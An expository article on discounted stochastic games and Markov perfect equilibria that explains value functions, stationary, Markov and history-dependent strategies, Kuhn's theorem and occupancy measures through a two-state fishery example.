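# Markov perfect equilibria in discounted stochastic games: kinds of strategy, existence, and the size of the strategy space

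## The model of states, actions and discounted payoffs

A discounted stochastic game is a mathematical model of several decision-makers, or agents, who act repeatedly in a world that their actions change. At each stage the world is in one of a finite number of states. The agents choose their actions simultaneously, each receives a payoff, and the world moves to a new state, partly by chance. Later payoffs count for less. In a Markov perfect equilibrium, each agent bases its actions only on the current state, and no agent could do better, from any state, by changing its own behaviour while the others keep to theirs.

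Lloyd Shapley defined the model in *Stochastic Games* (1953) for two agents with directly opposed interests. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. Later writers allowed any number of agents and any payoffs, and many call it a "Markov game". Deng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, list uses including advertising, pricing, fisheries and travelling inspectors. Stochastic games also underlie multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment.

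Much of the theory is about whether an equilibrium of this kind always exists and how hard it is to find one. The second question is important because the number of complete plans an agent has grows exponentially with the number of states.

### Games that agents play once

Suppose two agents share a fishing ground for a single season. Each can restrain itself or take all it can. If both restrain, each earns 2. If only one takes, the taker earns 3 and the other earns 0. If both take, each earns 1. Each agent earns more by taking, whether the other restrains (3 instead of 2) or takes (1 instead of 0), so both take.

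That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can raise its own payoff by changing only its own choice. Both agents would get higher payoffs from mutual restraint, so an equilibrium can be a poor result for everyone. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either agent could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by taking.

Agents may also choose their actions at random. Suppose two agents each show one side of a coin, and the first wins if the sides match and the second if they differ. Whichever sides they show, the loser would have won by showing the other side, so no pair of definite choices is an equilibrium. If both toss fair coins, neither can gain by switching to another strategy, because any strategy wins half the time against a fair toss. Nash proved in 1950 that every one-shot game with finitely many agents and actions has at least one equilibrium if agents may randomise.

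### Adding states

In a stochastic game each state holds a one-shot game of this kind, and the actions that the agents choose now affect which game they face next. Deng, Li and colleagues write the model as a list of six items, ⟨n, S, A, P, r, γ⟩:

- n is the number of agents.
- S is a finite set of states.
- A is the set of joint actions. A joint action a = (a¹, …, aⁿ) names one action for each agent, and agent i picks its part from a finite set Aⁱ.
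- P gives the transition probabilities. P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the next state is s′ when the agents play a in state s.
- r gives the payoffs, or rewards. Agent i receives rⁱ(s, a) when the agents play a in state s.
- γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. It sets the weight of the next stage relative to this one.

They assume that each agent has the same set of actions in every state, which simplifies the notation without loss of generality. Farina's lecture notes *Markov (aka stochastic) games* (2024) add a seventh item, a probability distribution over starting states. A Markov perfect equilibrium must be an equilibrium from every state, so it doesn't depend on the starting distribution.

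Vrieze (1987), in *Stochastic games with finite state and action spaces*, describes the order of events in one stage. Both agents know the current state and choose their actions simultaneously and independently, possibly using a chance device. The state and the chosen actions determine the agents' payoffs for the stage and the probabilities with which the next state is drawn. (Mertens and Neyman, in *Stochastic games have a value*, picture a referee who makes this draw.) Before the next stage begins, the agents learn each other's actions and the new state. Vrieze also assumes perfect recall, meaning that agents remember all past states and actions, though they need not use that memory.

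The fishing ground becomes a stochastic game, which I call the harvest example, once the stock can change. The game has two states, Good and Bad, and each of the two agents can restrain or take in either state. The payoffs in Good are those of the single season above. In Bad, an agent gets 1 for taking and 0 for restraining, whatever the other agent does. From either state, the next state is Good if both agents restrain and Bad otherwise. The discount factor is 0.9.

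| State | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Payoff to agent 1 | Payoff to agent 2 | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | restrain | restrain | 2 | 2 | Good |
| Good | restrain | take | 0 | 3 | Bad |
| Good | take | restrain | 3 | 0 | Bad |
| Good | take | take | 1 | 1 | Bad |
| Bad | restrain | restrain | 0 | 0 | Good |
| Bad | restrain | take | 0 | 1 | Bad |
| Bad | take | restrain | 1 | 0 | Bad |
| Bad | take | take | 1 | 1 | Bad |

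Every transition here is certain once the actions are fixed. In general, the next state may be random even then. For example, a stock might recover with probability 0.7 after a season of restraint. An action affects both the current payoff and the probabilities of the next state, and an action that raises the current payoff can also make a worse state more likely. In Good, if the other agent restrains, taking raises an agent's payoff by 1 this season but makes the stock Bad in the next.

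The model covers more kinds of game than it may seem to. A game with one state is an ordinary repeated game, in which the players play the same one-shot game over and over. If γ is also 0, future payoffs have no weight and only the one-shot game remains. Deng, Li and colleagues point out that a Markov perfect equilibrium is then a Nash equilibrium. The model can also represent a game that stops after a fixed number of stages, if the modeller includes the stage number in the state and adds a final state that pays everyone 0 and that play never leaves. If next season's stock depends on last season's catch as well as this season's, the modeller can include last season's catch in the state, which makes the set of states larger.

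### Why later payoffs count for less

A payoff that an agent receives t stages ahead has weight γᵗ in the agent's total. With γ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 is worth 0.9 one stage ahead, about 0.35 ten stages ahead and about 0.005 fifty stages ahead. *Uptake of Diagnostic Tests by Livestock Farmers* applies a two-state stochastic game to farmers' decisions about testing, and explains that next year's payoff carries no weight in the decision when γ = 0 and weighs as much as this year's when γ = 1.

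Vrieze interprets discounting in terms of interest. If money earns interest at rate α per stage, an agent who wants one unit t stages from now needs 1/(1 + α)ᵗ today, so the discount factor is 1/(1 + α). A discount factor of 0.9 corresponds to an interest rate of about 11 percent per stage.

Shapley's own model has no discounting. Instead, the game has some positive chance of ending for good after every stage, and each agent adds up the payoffs it receives until then. If the game ends with probability 1 − γ after each stage, whatever has happened, the expected total is the discounted sum. The agents collect the payoff of stage t only if the game survives t draws, which happens with probability γᵗ, so the expected contribution of that stage is γᵗ times its payoff. In the harvest example, the fishing ground would close for good with probability one in ten after each season, and the fishery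 would last ten seasons on average.

The stopping model is slightly more general, because Shapley let the chance of stopping vary with the state and the actions. Vrieze shows that such a game is equivalent to a discounted game whose discount factor may depend on the state and the actions. A fixed γ is the special case in which the chance of stopping is the same for all states and actions.

Either reading keeps the totals finite. Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, a set of student notes on the 1953 paper, writes M for the largest payoff in absolute size and s for the smallest chance of stopping. The expected total is then at most M + (1 − s)M + (1 − s)²M + …, which equals M/s. In discounted form the bound is M/(1 − γ). The largest payoff in the harvest example is 3, so no agent's expected discounted total can exceed 30. At γ = 1 the sum may have no finite value, so the definition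 excludes it. Farina allows γ = 1 only for games with a fixed number of stages. For endless play without discounting, theorists usually compare long-run average payoffs instead, and much of what follows changes or becomes far harder to prove.

Some authors, including Neyman in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*, multiply every total by 1 − γ, which puts totals on the scale of a single stage. With γ = 0.9, a steady payoff of 2 per stage has a value of 2 under this convention and 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 without it. The choice does not affect the players' incentives, and the figures below leave the factor out.

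### One agent

A stochastic game with a single agent is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It still has states, actions, payoffs and chance, but there are no other agents to respond to, so it is purely an optimisation problem. MDPs are the standard model of a single learner in reinforcement learning.

MDPs also arise within every game with more than one agent. If all agents but one play fixed stationary strategies, which depend only on the current state, the remaining agent faces an MDP on the same states. Farina writes out this MDP, in which the agent's payoff and transition probabilities for each action in a state are their expected values over the others' actions there.

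In the harvest example, if an agent's partner always restrains, the agent in Good can restrain, earn 2 and stay in Good, or take, earn 3 and move to Bad. In Bad it can restrain, earn 0 and return to Good, or take, earn 1 and stay in Bad. If the partner always takes, the next state is Bad whatever the agent does, and in both states the agent earns 1 by taking and 0 by restraining.

### The value function

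Fix a profile π, meaning one strategy for each agent, and let all the strategies be stationary. The value function of agent i gives its expected discounted payoff from each possible starting state:

Vᵢ(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | the game starts in s ],

where E stands for the expected value and rₜ for the payoff that agent i receives at stage t. The sum is infinite, but it need not be added up term by term. Everything after the first payoff carries at least one factor γ, so

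Vᵢ(s) = E[ r₀ ] + γ · E[ r₁ + γr₂ + … ].

The second bracket is the same kind of sum, started one stage later. If the state at stage 1 is s′, its expected value is Vᵢ(s′), because the strategies and the transition probabilities depend only on the state and the game looks the same from s′ at stage 1 as it would at stage 0. (With strategies that changed from stage to stage, this step would fail.) Averaging over the agents' actions and over the next state gives the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

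Vᵢ(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · [ rⁱ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ(s′) ].

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agents play the joint action a in state s. The first sum is over joint actions and the second is over next states s′. The value of a state is the expected payoff now plus γ times the expected value of the next state.

There is one such equation for each state, and the unknown values appear in them only multiplied by constants. The Bellman equation for a fixed profile is therefore a system of linear equations, with as many unknowns as there are states. Let r now be the column of the agent's expected payoffs in each state under π, let P be the square matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under π, and let I be the identity matrix. The system reads V = r + γPV, or (I − γP)V = r, and its solution is

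V = (I − γP)⁻¹ r.

This requires that the matrix I − γP have an inverse. Farina argues that the matrix is strictly diagonally dominant, meaning that in each row the absolute value of the diagonal entry is larger than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries. In the row of state s the diagonal entry is 1 − γP(s, s) and the absolute values of the others add up to γ(1 − P(s, s)), which is smaller by exactly 1 − γ. To see why this is enough, suppose some column x satisfies (I − γP)x = 0, so that x = γPx. Each entry of Px is an average of entries of x, so no entry of γPx can exceed γ times the largest entry of x in absolute value. That largest absolute value is therefore at most γ times itself, and since γ is below 1, it must be 0. Only the zero column solves the equation, so the inverse exists.

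Neyman gives a different proof. When I − γP is multiplied by the partial sum I + γP + γ²P² + … + γᵏPᵏ, the middle terms cancel and leave I − γᵏ⁺¹Pᵏ⁺¹. This approaches I as k grows, so the infinite sum is the inverse. The entry of Pᵗ in row s and column s′ is the probability that play starting in s is in s′ after t stages, so the same entry of (I − γP)⁻¹ is the expected discounted number of visits to s′. The formula for V multiplies the expected discounted number of visits to each state by the payoff there and sums over the states.

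The value is linear in the payoffs. Adding a constant c to every payoff adds c/(1 − γ) to every value and, as Vrieze observes, changes nothing else of substance in the game. The value is not linear in the strategies, because they also enter the matrix that has to be inverted. Deng, Mguni and colleagues (2021) identify this as a source of difficulty in the proofs in *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games*, an earlier version of the 2022 article.

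### Values in the harvest example

Suppose both agents always restrain. From Good they earn 2 each and stay in Good, so V(Good) = 2 + 0.9 · V(Good), which gives V(Good) = 2/0.1 = 20. From Bad they earn 0 and move to Good, so V(Bad) = 0 + 0.9 · 20 = 18. Starting in Bad instead of Good lowers each agent's total discounted payoff by 2, because the agent earns 0 instead of 2 in the first season.

The matrix formula gives the same numbers. With the states in the order Good, Bad, both rows of P are (1, 0), since the next state is Good from either one. The rows of I − γP are (0.1, 0) and (−0.9, 1), and the rows of its inverse are (10, 0) and (9, 1). Starting from Bad, the only visit to Bad is in the first period, and the discounted number of later visits to Good is 9. With payoffs of 2 in Good and 0 in Bad, the values are 10 · 2 = 20 from Good and 9 · 2 = 18 from Bad.

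Suppose both agents always take. The stock is then Bad in every season after the first. Each agent earns 1 per season whether the stock is Good or Bad, so each agent's value is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 from either state.

Both of these profiles are deterministic. If each agent instead tosses a fair coin every season to choose between restraining and taking, its expected payoff is (2 + 0 + 3 + 1)/4 = 1.5 in Good and 0.5 in Bad, and the next state is Good with probability 1/4. The Bellman equations are V(Good) = 1.5 + 0.9 · [¼V(Good) + ¾V(Bad)] and V(Bad) = 0.5 + 0.9 · [¼V(Good) + ¾V(Bad)]. Their solution is 8.25 in Good and 7.25 in Bad, so two agents who toss coins earn less than two who always take.

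## Kinds of strategy by what they may depend on

The profiles valued above prescribe the same behaviour whenever the stock is in the same state. Agents need not act that way, because they also know how the stock got there. At stage t an agent knows the history

hₜ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, sₜ),

which lists every state up to the current one and every joint action before it. Puterman and Chan (2022), in *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*, leave past payoffs out of the list, because the states and actions determine them.

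A strategy is a function that assigns behaviour to every history an agent may face. Strategies differ in how much of the history they may use and in whether they may randomise. Write H for the set of all histories, ℕ for the set of stage numbers and Δ(Aⁱ) for the set of probability distributions over agent i's actions. Each arrow in the table points from what the agent may take into account to what it does. The examples come from the harvest game, where the first season is numbered 0.

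| Kind | Pure form | Randomised form | Pure example | Randomised example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-dependent | H → Aⁱ | H → Δ(Aⁱ) | Restrain until the other takes, then take for ever | Restrain, but toss a coin after any season in which the other took |
| Markov | S × ℕ → Aⁱ | S × ℕ → Δ(Aⁱ) | Restrain for ten seasons, then take | Restrain in season t with probability 1/(t + 1) |
| Stationary | S → Aⁱ | S → Δ(Aⁱ) | Restrain in Good, take in Bad | Restrain in Good with probability 0.8, take in Bad |

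A history-dependent strategy is Markov if it depends only on the current state and the stage number, and a Markov strategy is stationary if it does not depend on the stage number. A randomised strategy is pure if it always puts probability 1 on a single action. Neither the stationary class nor the pure class contains the other, because restraining in Good with probability 0.8 is stationary but not pure, and the ten-season rule is pure but not stationary.

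The rule "restrain until the other takes, then take for ever" is a trigger rule. To see that it is not Markov, start in Good and compare two histories. In one, both agents restrain in seasons 0 and 1. In the other, agent 2 takes in season 0, which makes the stock Bad, and both restrain in season 1, which restores it. Either way the stock is Good in season 2, yet agent 1's trigger rule prescribes restraint after one history and taking after the other. (Agent 1 has broken its own rule in the second history, but a strategy must cover such histories too.)

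If play starts in Good and agent 1 never breaks the trigger rule, the rule produces the same actions as "restrain in Good, take in Bad". The stock turns Bad as soon as agent 2 takes, and it stays Bad because agent 1 then takes every season. The two rules differ only after agent 1 has made a mistake, or if play starts in Bad, where the trigger rule begins with restraint.

A history-dependent strategy may prescribe something different after each possible history, and the harvest example has 2 · 4ᵗ possible histories at stage t, which is more than two million at stage 10. Puterman and Chan conclude that agents generally cannot implement such strategies over long horizons. A stationary strategy needs only one decision rule per state, which is why Vrieze, in *Stochastic Games and Stationary Strategies*, prefers it where it suffices.

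### Payoff-relevant history

The description of a stochastic game includes its set of states. Economists often begin with a dynamic game whose states are not specified, and must decide which past events belong in the state. Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, observed that researchers had mostly made this decision case by case, and proposed deriving the state from the game itself. Roughly, two histories count as the same state if the choices, payoffs and transitions that can follow them are the same. Any other difference between the histories is payoff-irrelevant, and a Markov strategy does not depend on it.

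The exact definition sorts the histories at each stage into groups. A sorting is consistent if all histories in a group leave the same actions available and it also meets a condition on preferences. If the other agents treat the histories in each group alike, every agent must rank its own plans for the rest of the game the same way after every history in a group. Putting each history in its own group is always consistent, but it merges nothing. Maskin and Tirole prove that there is exactly one coarsest consistent sorting, and its groups are the payoff-relevant states. When the others distinguish fewer histories, an agent can merge histories too, so any two consistent sortings combine into a coarser one that is still consistent. All agents share one sorting provided that those who act at the same stage can affect each other's choices. The original proof does not cover infinite action sets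 or agents who cannot condition on calendar time. A later note, *Payoff-Relevant States in Dynamic Games with Infinite Action Spaces*, extends it to both.

Finding the coarsest sorting directly is awkward, so Maskin and Tirole also give a test. Let uᵢ(h, f) be agent i's total payoff if the joint actions f follow the history h. Two histories h and h′ belong together if they leave the same actions available and if, for each agent i, there are a number α > 0 and a function β with

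uᵢ(h′, f) = α · uᵢ(h, f) + β(a⁻ⁱ) for every future f,

where a⁻ⁱ stands for the other agents' actions at the current stage. Multiplying payoffs by a positive number does not change their ranking, and agent i has no influence on β.

Take two histories of the harvest example, of lengths t and t′, that end in the same state. An agent's total payoff is what it has earned so far plus 0.9^t (or 0.9^t′) times the discounted payoffs still to come. Those future payoffs depend on f in the same way after both histories, so the equation holds with α = 0.9^(t′ − t) and a constant β that accounts for the difference in past earnings. Neither the route to the current state nor the stage number is therefore payoff-relevant.

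The test also merges Good and Bad, which is more surprising. The same joint action leads to the same next state from either, so only the current payoff differs. Whatever an agent does, it earns 2 more in Good than in Bad if the other agent restrains, and the same in both if the other takes, so the equation holds with α = 1 and β equal to 2 or 0. In both states, restraint is better than taking by 0.9 · 2 − 1 = 0.8 if the other agent always restrains, and taking is better by 1 if the other always takes. An agent has a reason to treat Good and Bad differently only if it expects the other agent to do so. Maskin and Tirole call this "bootstrapping", and their definition excludes it.

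By their definition, "restrain in Good, take in Bad" is not a Markov strategy. In the usual theory of stochastic games it is Markov and even stationary, because a stationary strategy may depend on any state the modeller lists, and Good and Bad are both listed. The two definitions disagree here because the payoffs happen to make the gain from taking independent of the stock. If a lone taker in Good earned 3.1 instead of 3, the gain would depend on the stock, and both definitions would let a Markov strategy treat the two states differently.

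A change of 0.1 can decide which strategies are admissible, an apparent weakness of the definition that Maskin and Tirole raise themselves. When agents always have at least three actions, almost any small change in the payoffs makes every history payoff-relevant, so the restriction to Markov strategies excludes nothing. They respond by keeping only the equilibria of the changed game that are close to Markov perfect equilibria of the original. They prove that such equilibria exist for almost all games that have a last stage and share a given sorting of histories.

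### Putting the past into the state

A modeller can also enlarge the state with events that affect no future payoff. Suppose the state in the harvest example includes last season's joint action as well as the stock. The rule "do what the other agent did last season" is history-dependent in the original game and stationary in the enlarged one. The enlarged game has 10 states instead of 2, because Good and Bad each need a copy for each of the four joint actions and another for the opening season. Only six of these can occur here, since last season's actions determine the stock, but all ten might occur in a game with random transitions. Remembering the last m joint actions multiplies the number of states by about 4ᵐ, or by about kⁿᵐ with n agents who have k actions each.

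The trigger rule needs a smaller addition to the state, a single yes-or-no entry for whether agent 2 has ever taken. This entry makes agent 1's rule stationary and only doubles the number of states. For some strategies, no finite enlargement of the state space is enough. For example, "take if the other has taken in more than half of the seasons so far" requires a running count with no upper limit.

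Work on the evolution of cooperation uses the same approach. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* studies players whose behaviour depends only on the last round. It treats the four possible combinations of their actions as the states of a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the current one. The long-run frequencies of these states determine each player's average payoff, which is a benefit b times how often the other player cooperates, minus a cost c times how often the player itself cooperates.

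Under Maskin and Tirole's definition these additions would make no difference, because the test merges the copies again. They can make a large difference if the modeller's list of states is final. Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2013), in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory*, note that strategies which punish on the basis of payoff-irrelevant history greatly enlarge the set of equilibrium outcomes in repeated games. In one of their examples, firms decide in turn whether to enter a market, and each sees only what happened in the previous period. That outcome no longer affects anyone's payoff, but an entrant can still base its choice on it.

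### When the stage number matters

In an infinite discounted game, the game remaining at stage 50 is the same as the game that began at stage 0, except that every payoff is multiplied by γ⁵⁰. This does not change any agent's preferences, so agents have no reason to act differently because of the stage number. Likewise, if the fishery has the same chance of closing after each season, an open fishery's expected remaining life does not depend on its age.

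If everyone knows that the fishery will last a fixed number of seasons, the best action can depend on the season as well as the stock. Suppose it lasts three seasons, the stock starts Good, and the other agent always restrains. In the last season taking pays 3 and restraining pays 2, so the agent should take, since no later season follows. In the second season, taking gains 1 at once but leaves the stock Bad, which lowers the last payoff from 3 to 1. Discounted by one season, that loss is 1.8, so the agent should restrain. The same holds in the first season. The best plan earns 2 + 0.9 · 2 + 0.81 · 3 = 6.23, against 5.42 for restraining throughout. No stationary strategy can produce this plan, because the stock is Good in all three seasons but the agent restrains in the first two and takes in the last.

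Farina notes that stationary strategies are typically not optimal in games with a fixed last stage, because the best action depends on the time left. Theorists solve such games backwards from the end, as in the calculation above. Including the stage number in the state makes the best plan stationary again, but a ten-season fishery then has 21 states instead of 2. Maskin and Tirole also consider games that repeat a cycle, such as a fishery with alternating spring and autumn seasons. In these games, the state must include the position in the cycle but not the full stage number.

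An agent also loses nothing by using a stationary strategy if the others do, because it then faces an MDP. Wu (2023) presents a theorem that every history-dependent strategy in an MDP has a Markov counterpart with the same probability of each state and action at every stage. The counterpart chooses action a in state s at stage t with the probability that the original strategy chooses a, given that the state at stage t is s. The expected discounted payoff depends only on these probabilities, so memory cannot raise it. Puterman and Chan state that in an infinite-horizon MDP some pure stationary strategy is at least as good as every other strategy. The argument fails if the other agents use memory, since the current state then no longer determines how they will act.

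Other objectives can make memory necessary. Vrieze notes that agents who care about their long-run average payoff generally need history-dependent strategies to play nearly optimally. The standard example is the Big Match, a small zero-sum game that Gillette introduced in 1957. Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, finds that agents may also need memory when they do not know exactly how much weight later payoffs carry. Finite zero-sum games have optimal Markov strategies when the weights are known, but an agent that wants one strategy to be nearly optimal for a whole range of weights may have to take the past into account. If play so far has gone well under some weights, the agent can adjust its later actions to favour the others.

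The economist Ariel Rubinstein, whom Maskin and Tirole quote, objected that stationary strategies also make implausible assumptions about what agents expect. If a bargainer's stationary strategy is to demand half of a surplus, the other side must expect a demand for half in the next period even after the bargainer has demanded 60 percent for 17 periods in a row. Maskin and Tirole accept the point but do not count it against Markov strategies. They think the example calls for a different model, in which agents are unsure of each other's preferences and revise their beliefs as they watch each other act.

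### Names that differ between authors

Terms for kinds of strategy vary in meaning across the literature. Neyman, and Sorin in *Classification and Basic Tools*, use them in their usual game-theoretic senses, while Deng and colleagues define strategies as functions of the state from the start.

| Word | Neyman and Sorin | Other uses | Sense below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure strategy | One action for every history | Deng and colleagues: one action for every state | One action wherever the agent may have to act |
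| Behavioural strategy | A distribution over actions for every history | Deng and colleagues: a distribution for every state | A distribution for every state, unless the text adds "history-dependent" |
| Mixed strategy | A random draw, before play, of a history-dependent pure strategy | Deng and colleagues: a random draw of a plan with one action per state | A random draw of a whole pure strategy before play |
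| Markov strategy | Depends on state and stage | Deng and colleagues: "Markovian" means state only; Maskin and Tirole: payoff-relevant history only | Depends on state and possibly stage |
| Stationary strategy | Depends on state only | Puterman and Chan: the same decision rule at every stage | Depends on state only |

Puterman and Chan's wording would also allow a rule such as "repeat your last action", which is the same at every stage but depends on more than the current state. They set such cases aside. Like Farina, they say "policy" where game theorists say "strategy".

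## Behavioural and mixed strategies and when they are equivalent

*Behavior strategies and Kuhn's Theorem* (Maschler, Solan and Zamir) describes the two ways to randomise in a game with several moves. An agent can draw a whole pure strategy once, before play (a mixed strategy), or randomise each time it acts (a behavioural strategy). All the randomised examples so far use behavioural strategies. The two kinds coincide in a one-shot game, because a pure strategy is then a single action.

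### One draw or a new draw each season

Suppose agent 1 in the harvest example tosses a fair coin before the first season. Agent 1 always restrains after heads and always takes after tails. Agent 2 restrains in Good and takes in Bad, and the stock starts in Good.

After heads, both agents restrain in every season, and agent 1's total is 20. After tails, agent 1 earns 3 in season 0 and the stock turns Bad. Both agents then take in every later season, so agent 1's total is 3 + 0.9 · 10 = 12. Agent 1's expected total from the mixed strategy is the average, 16.

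Now suppose agent 1 tosses the coin again every season, restraining on heads and taking on tails. This is a stationary behavioural strategy with probability ½ on each action in both states. Once the stock is Bad it never recovers, because agent 2 takes there, and agent 1 earns ½ per season on average, which is worth 5. The Bellman equation for Good is

V(Good) = ½ · [2 + 0.9 · V(Good)] + ½ · [3 + 0.9 · 5],

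and its solution is 4.75/0.55, or about 8.64.

Under both strategies, agent 1 restrains with probability ½ in every season, but the correlation between its actions in different seasons differs. Under the mixed strategy, if it restrains in one season, it restrains in all of them, so the stock is still Good in season 10 with probability ½. Under the behavioural strategy, it tosses a new coin each season, so the stock is still Good in season 10 only if ten tosses in a row come up heads, which has a probability of about 1 in 1,000.

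### Kuhn's theorem

A behavioural strategy can reproduce the mixture if it uses memory. Agent 1 tosses the coin in season 0 and repeats its own first action in every later season. Every course of play then has the same probability as under the mixed strategy.

Harold Kuhn proved in *Extensive Games and the Problem of Information* (1953) that if an agent has perfect recall, a condition on its memory, each of its mixed strategies has an equivalent behavioural strategy, possibly a history-dependent one. Two strategies are equivalent if they give every course of play the same probability, whatever strategies the other agents use. Every behavioural strategy also has an equivalent mixed one. Equivalent strategies lead to the same expected payoffs for all agents.

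Kuhn's model is a tree of positions, grouped into information sets. Positions in the same information set look the same to the agent. Under perfect recall, as defined in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two positions may belong to the same information set only if the agent passed through the same information sets and took the same actions on the way to both. The agent can then work out its own past from its current information set.

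*Conditional Recall* (2025) divides perfect recall into three independent properties: agents never forget what they did, they never forget what they knew, and past, present and future are unambiguous to them. A fisher who sees a Bad stock but cannot remember whether its own catch caused this has forgotten what it did. A fisher who cannot remember whether last season's stock was Good has forgotten what it knew. For a fisher who cannot tell this season from a later one that looks the same, present and future are ambiguous. In a stochastic game all agents see every state and every joint action, so, as Sorin notes, they have perfect recall and Kuhn's theorem applies.

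The construction from mixed to behavioural uses conditional probability. Let ν be a mixed strategy and h a history. Write ν(h) for the total probability of the pure strategies that agree with the agent's own actions in h, and ν(h, a) for the probability of those that also choose action a next. Neyman defines the behavioural strategy b by

b(a | h) = ν(h, a) / ν(h).

An observer who knows ν and has watched the play so far would assign this probability to the action a. If ν(h) = 0, the agent never brings about the history h, and b may prescribe anything there.

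In the example, both plans are still possible in season 0, so b restrains with probability ½. If agent 1 has restrained in every season so far, only "always restrain" agrees with the history, and b restrains with probability 1. If it has restrained in one season and taken in another, neither plan agrees with the history, and b can assign any probability to restraining; one convenient choice is to repeat the first action.

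To see why this works, write the probability of a course of play as a product of three factors, which come from chance, from the other agents and from agent i itself. Only agent i's own factor could differ between ν and b. Under b it is

b(a₀ | h₀) · b(a₁ | h₁) · … · b(aₜ | hₜ),

where each a stands for agent i's own action. A pure strategy agrees with the longer history h₁ exactly if it agrees with h₀ and chooses a₀ there, so ν(h₀, a₀) = ν(h₁). Each numerator therefore cancels the next denominator, and only ν(hₜ, aₜ) remains. That is the probability that the single draw before play produces these actions. The agent needs perfect recall for this, because b depends on its own earlier actions.

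Conversely, an agent can turn a behavioural strategy b into an equivalent mixed strategy by making all its draws in advance. For every history h, it draws an action from b(· | h), independently of the other draws, and records it. The complete record is a pure strategy, and its probability distribution is a mixed strategy. During play, the agent looks up the action recorded for the current history. Histories grow longer with every stage, so no history occurs twice in one course of play and the agent never uses the same draw twice. It therefore makes no difference whether the agent draws the action beforehand or on reaching h.

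Kuhn's theorem covered finite game trees, but a discounted game has infinitely many periods. Robert Aumann extended the theorem to infinite games in *Mixed and Behavior Strategies in Infinite Extensive Games* (1964). With finitely many states and actions the extension is fairly easy, because there are only countably many histories and independent draws for all of them have a well-defined joint distribution. If an agent may choose any catch between zero and some maximum, there are uncountably many histories, and a separate draw for each need not give a strategy with a well-defined expected payoff. Sorin describes a solution, which goes back to Aumann, in which the agent observes one random signal before play and then follows a pure strategy that depends on the history and the signal. Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2021), in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form*, prove a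 version for continuous action sets that does not need an explicit order of moves.

A mixed strategy earns the average payoff of the pure strategies it draws from, so against given opponents it cannot earn more than the best of those pure strategies. In the example, the mixed strategy's payoff of 16 lies between the pure strategies' payoffs of 12 and 20. By Kuhn's theorem, the same is true of behavioural strategies. Neyman concludes that an agent with perfect recall can reach the same best payoff with pure, mixed or behavioural strategies.

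### Mixtures over stationary plans

The pure strategies in Kuhn's theorem may depend on the whole history, whereas Deng and colleagues mix only over plans that fix one action for each state. The harvest example has four such plans, one for each pair of actions in Good and Bad, including "always restrain" and "always take". The set of mixtures over these plans is not the same as the set of stationary behavioural strategies, and Kuhn's theorem does not make the two equivalent.

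In the first two seasons, with the same agent 2 and a Good stock at the start, an agent that tosses a new coin each season has probability ¼ of restraining in season 0 and then taking in season 1, with the stock Good both times. No mixture over the four plans can produce this, because each plan prescribes the same action whenever the stock is Good. Conversely, the half-and-half mixture restrains in season 0 with probability ½, and if it does, it is certain to restrain in season 1. No stationary behavioural strategy can match this, because it must restrain with the same probability in both seasons.

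For the same reason, almost every book that an agent could fill in by tossing all its coins in advance is a history-dependent strategy, not a stationary one. Such a book could contain entries such as "restrain in season 0, take in season 1, restrain in season 2 if the stock is Good".

### Occupancy measures

Although no stationary strategy reproduces the mixture's courses of play, one does earn the same payoff of 16 from Good. To find it, one counts how often the agent takes each action in each state, with less weight on later seasons. The discounted occupancy measure of agent i's strategy is

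μ(s, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1{sₜ = s, aₜ = a} ],

where a is agent i's own action and 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 if it does not. It depends on the starting state and on the other agents' strategies. Its entries add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 in the harvest example. With the same agent 2 and a Good stock at the start, agent 1's strategies have these occupancies:

| Strategy of agent 1 | Good, restrain | Good, take | Bad, restrain | Bad, take | Payoff |
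|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always restrain | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Always take | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 12 |
| Half-and-half mixture | 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 16 |
| New coin toss each season | 0.91 | 0.91 | 4.09 | 4.09 | 8.64 |

If the others' strategies are stationary, an agent's payoff is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the pair's occupancy times the expected payoff of that action in that state. For the mixture this gives 5 · 2 + 0.5 · 3 + 4.5 · 1 = 16. Any other strategy with the same occupancies would also earn 16.

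Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, show that a stationary strategy with the same occupancies always exists. It chooses each action with the share that the action has in the occupancy of the state:

π(a | s) = μ(s, a) / Σ_b μ(s, b).

In Good this gives 5/5.5 = 10/11 for restraining, and in Bad it gives probability 1 for taking. The Bellman equation confirms the payoff. Once the stock is Bad, agent 1 takes for ever and earns 10, so

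V(Good) = (10/11) · [2 + 0.9 · V(Good)] + (1/11) · [3 + 0.9 · 10],

and the solution is V(Good) = 16.

The general proof for finite games counts visits. Let μ(s) be the sum of μ(s, a) over the agent's actions. Play visits a state s′ either at the start or by moving there from some other visit, so

μ(s′) = 1{s′ is the starting state} + γ Σ μ(s) π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a),

where the sum is over s and a, and P already averages over the others' actions. This holds for the original strategy however much memory it uses, because the next state depends only on the current state and action. It also holds for the stationary strategy π. With π fixed it is a system of linear equations with exactly one solution, since the matrix is the transpose of I − γP, which has an inverse. The two strategies must therefore have the same occupancies.

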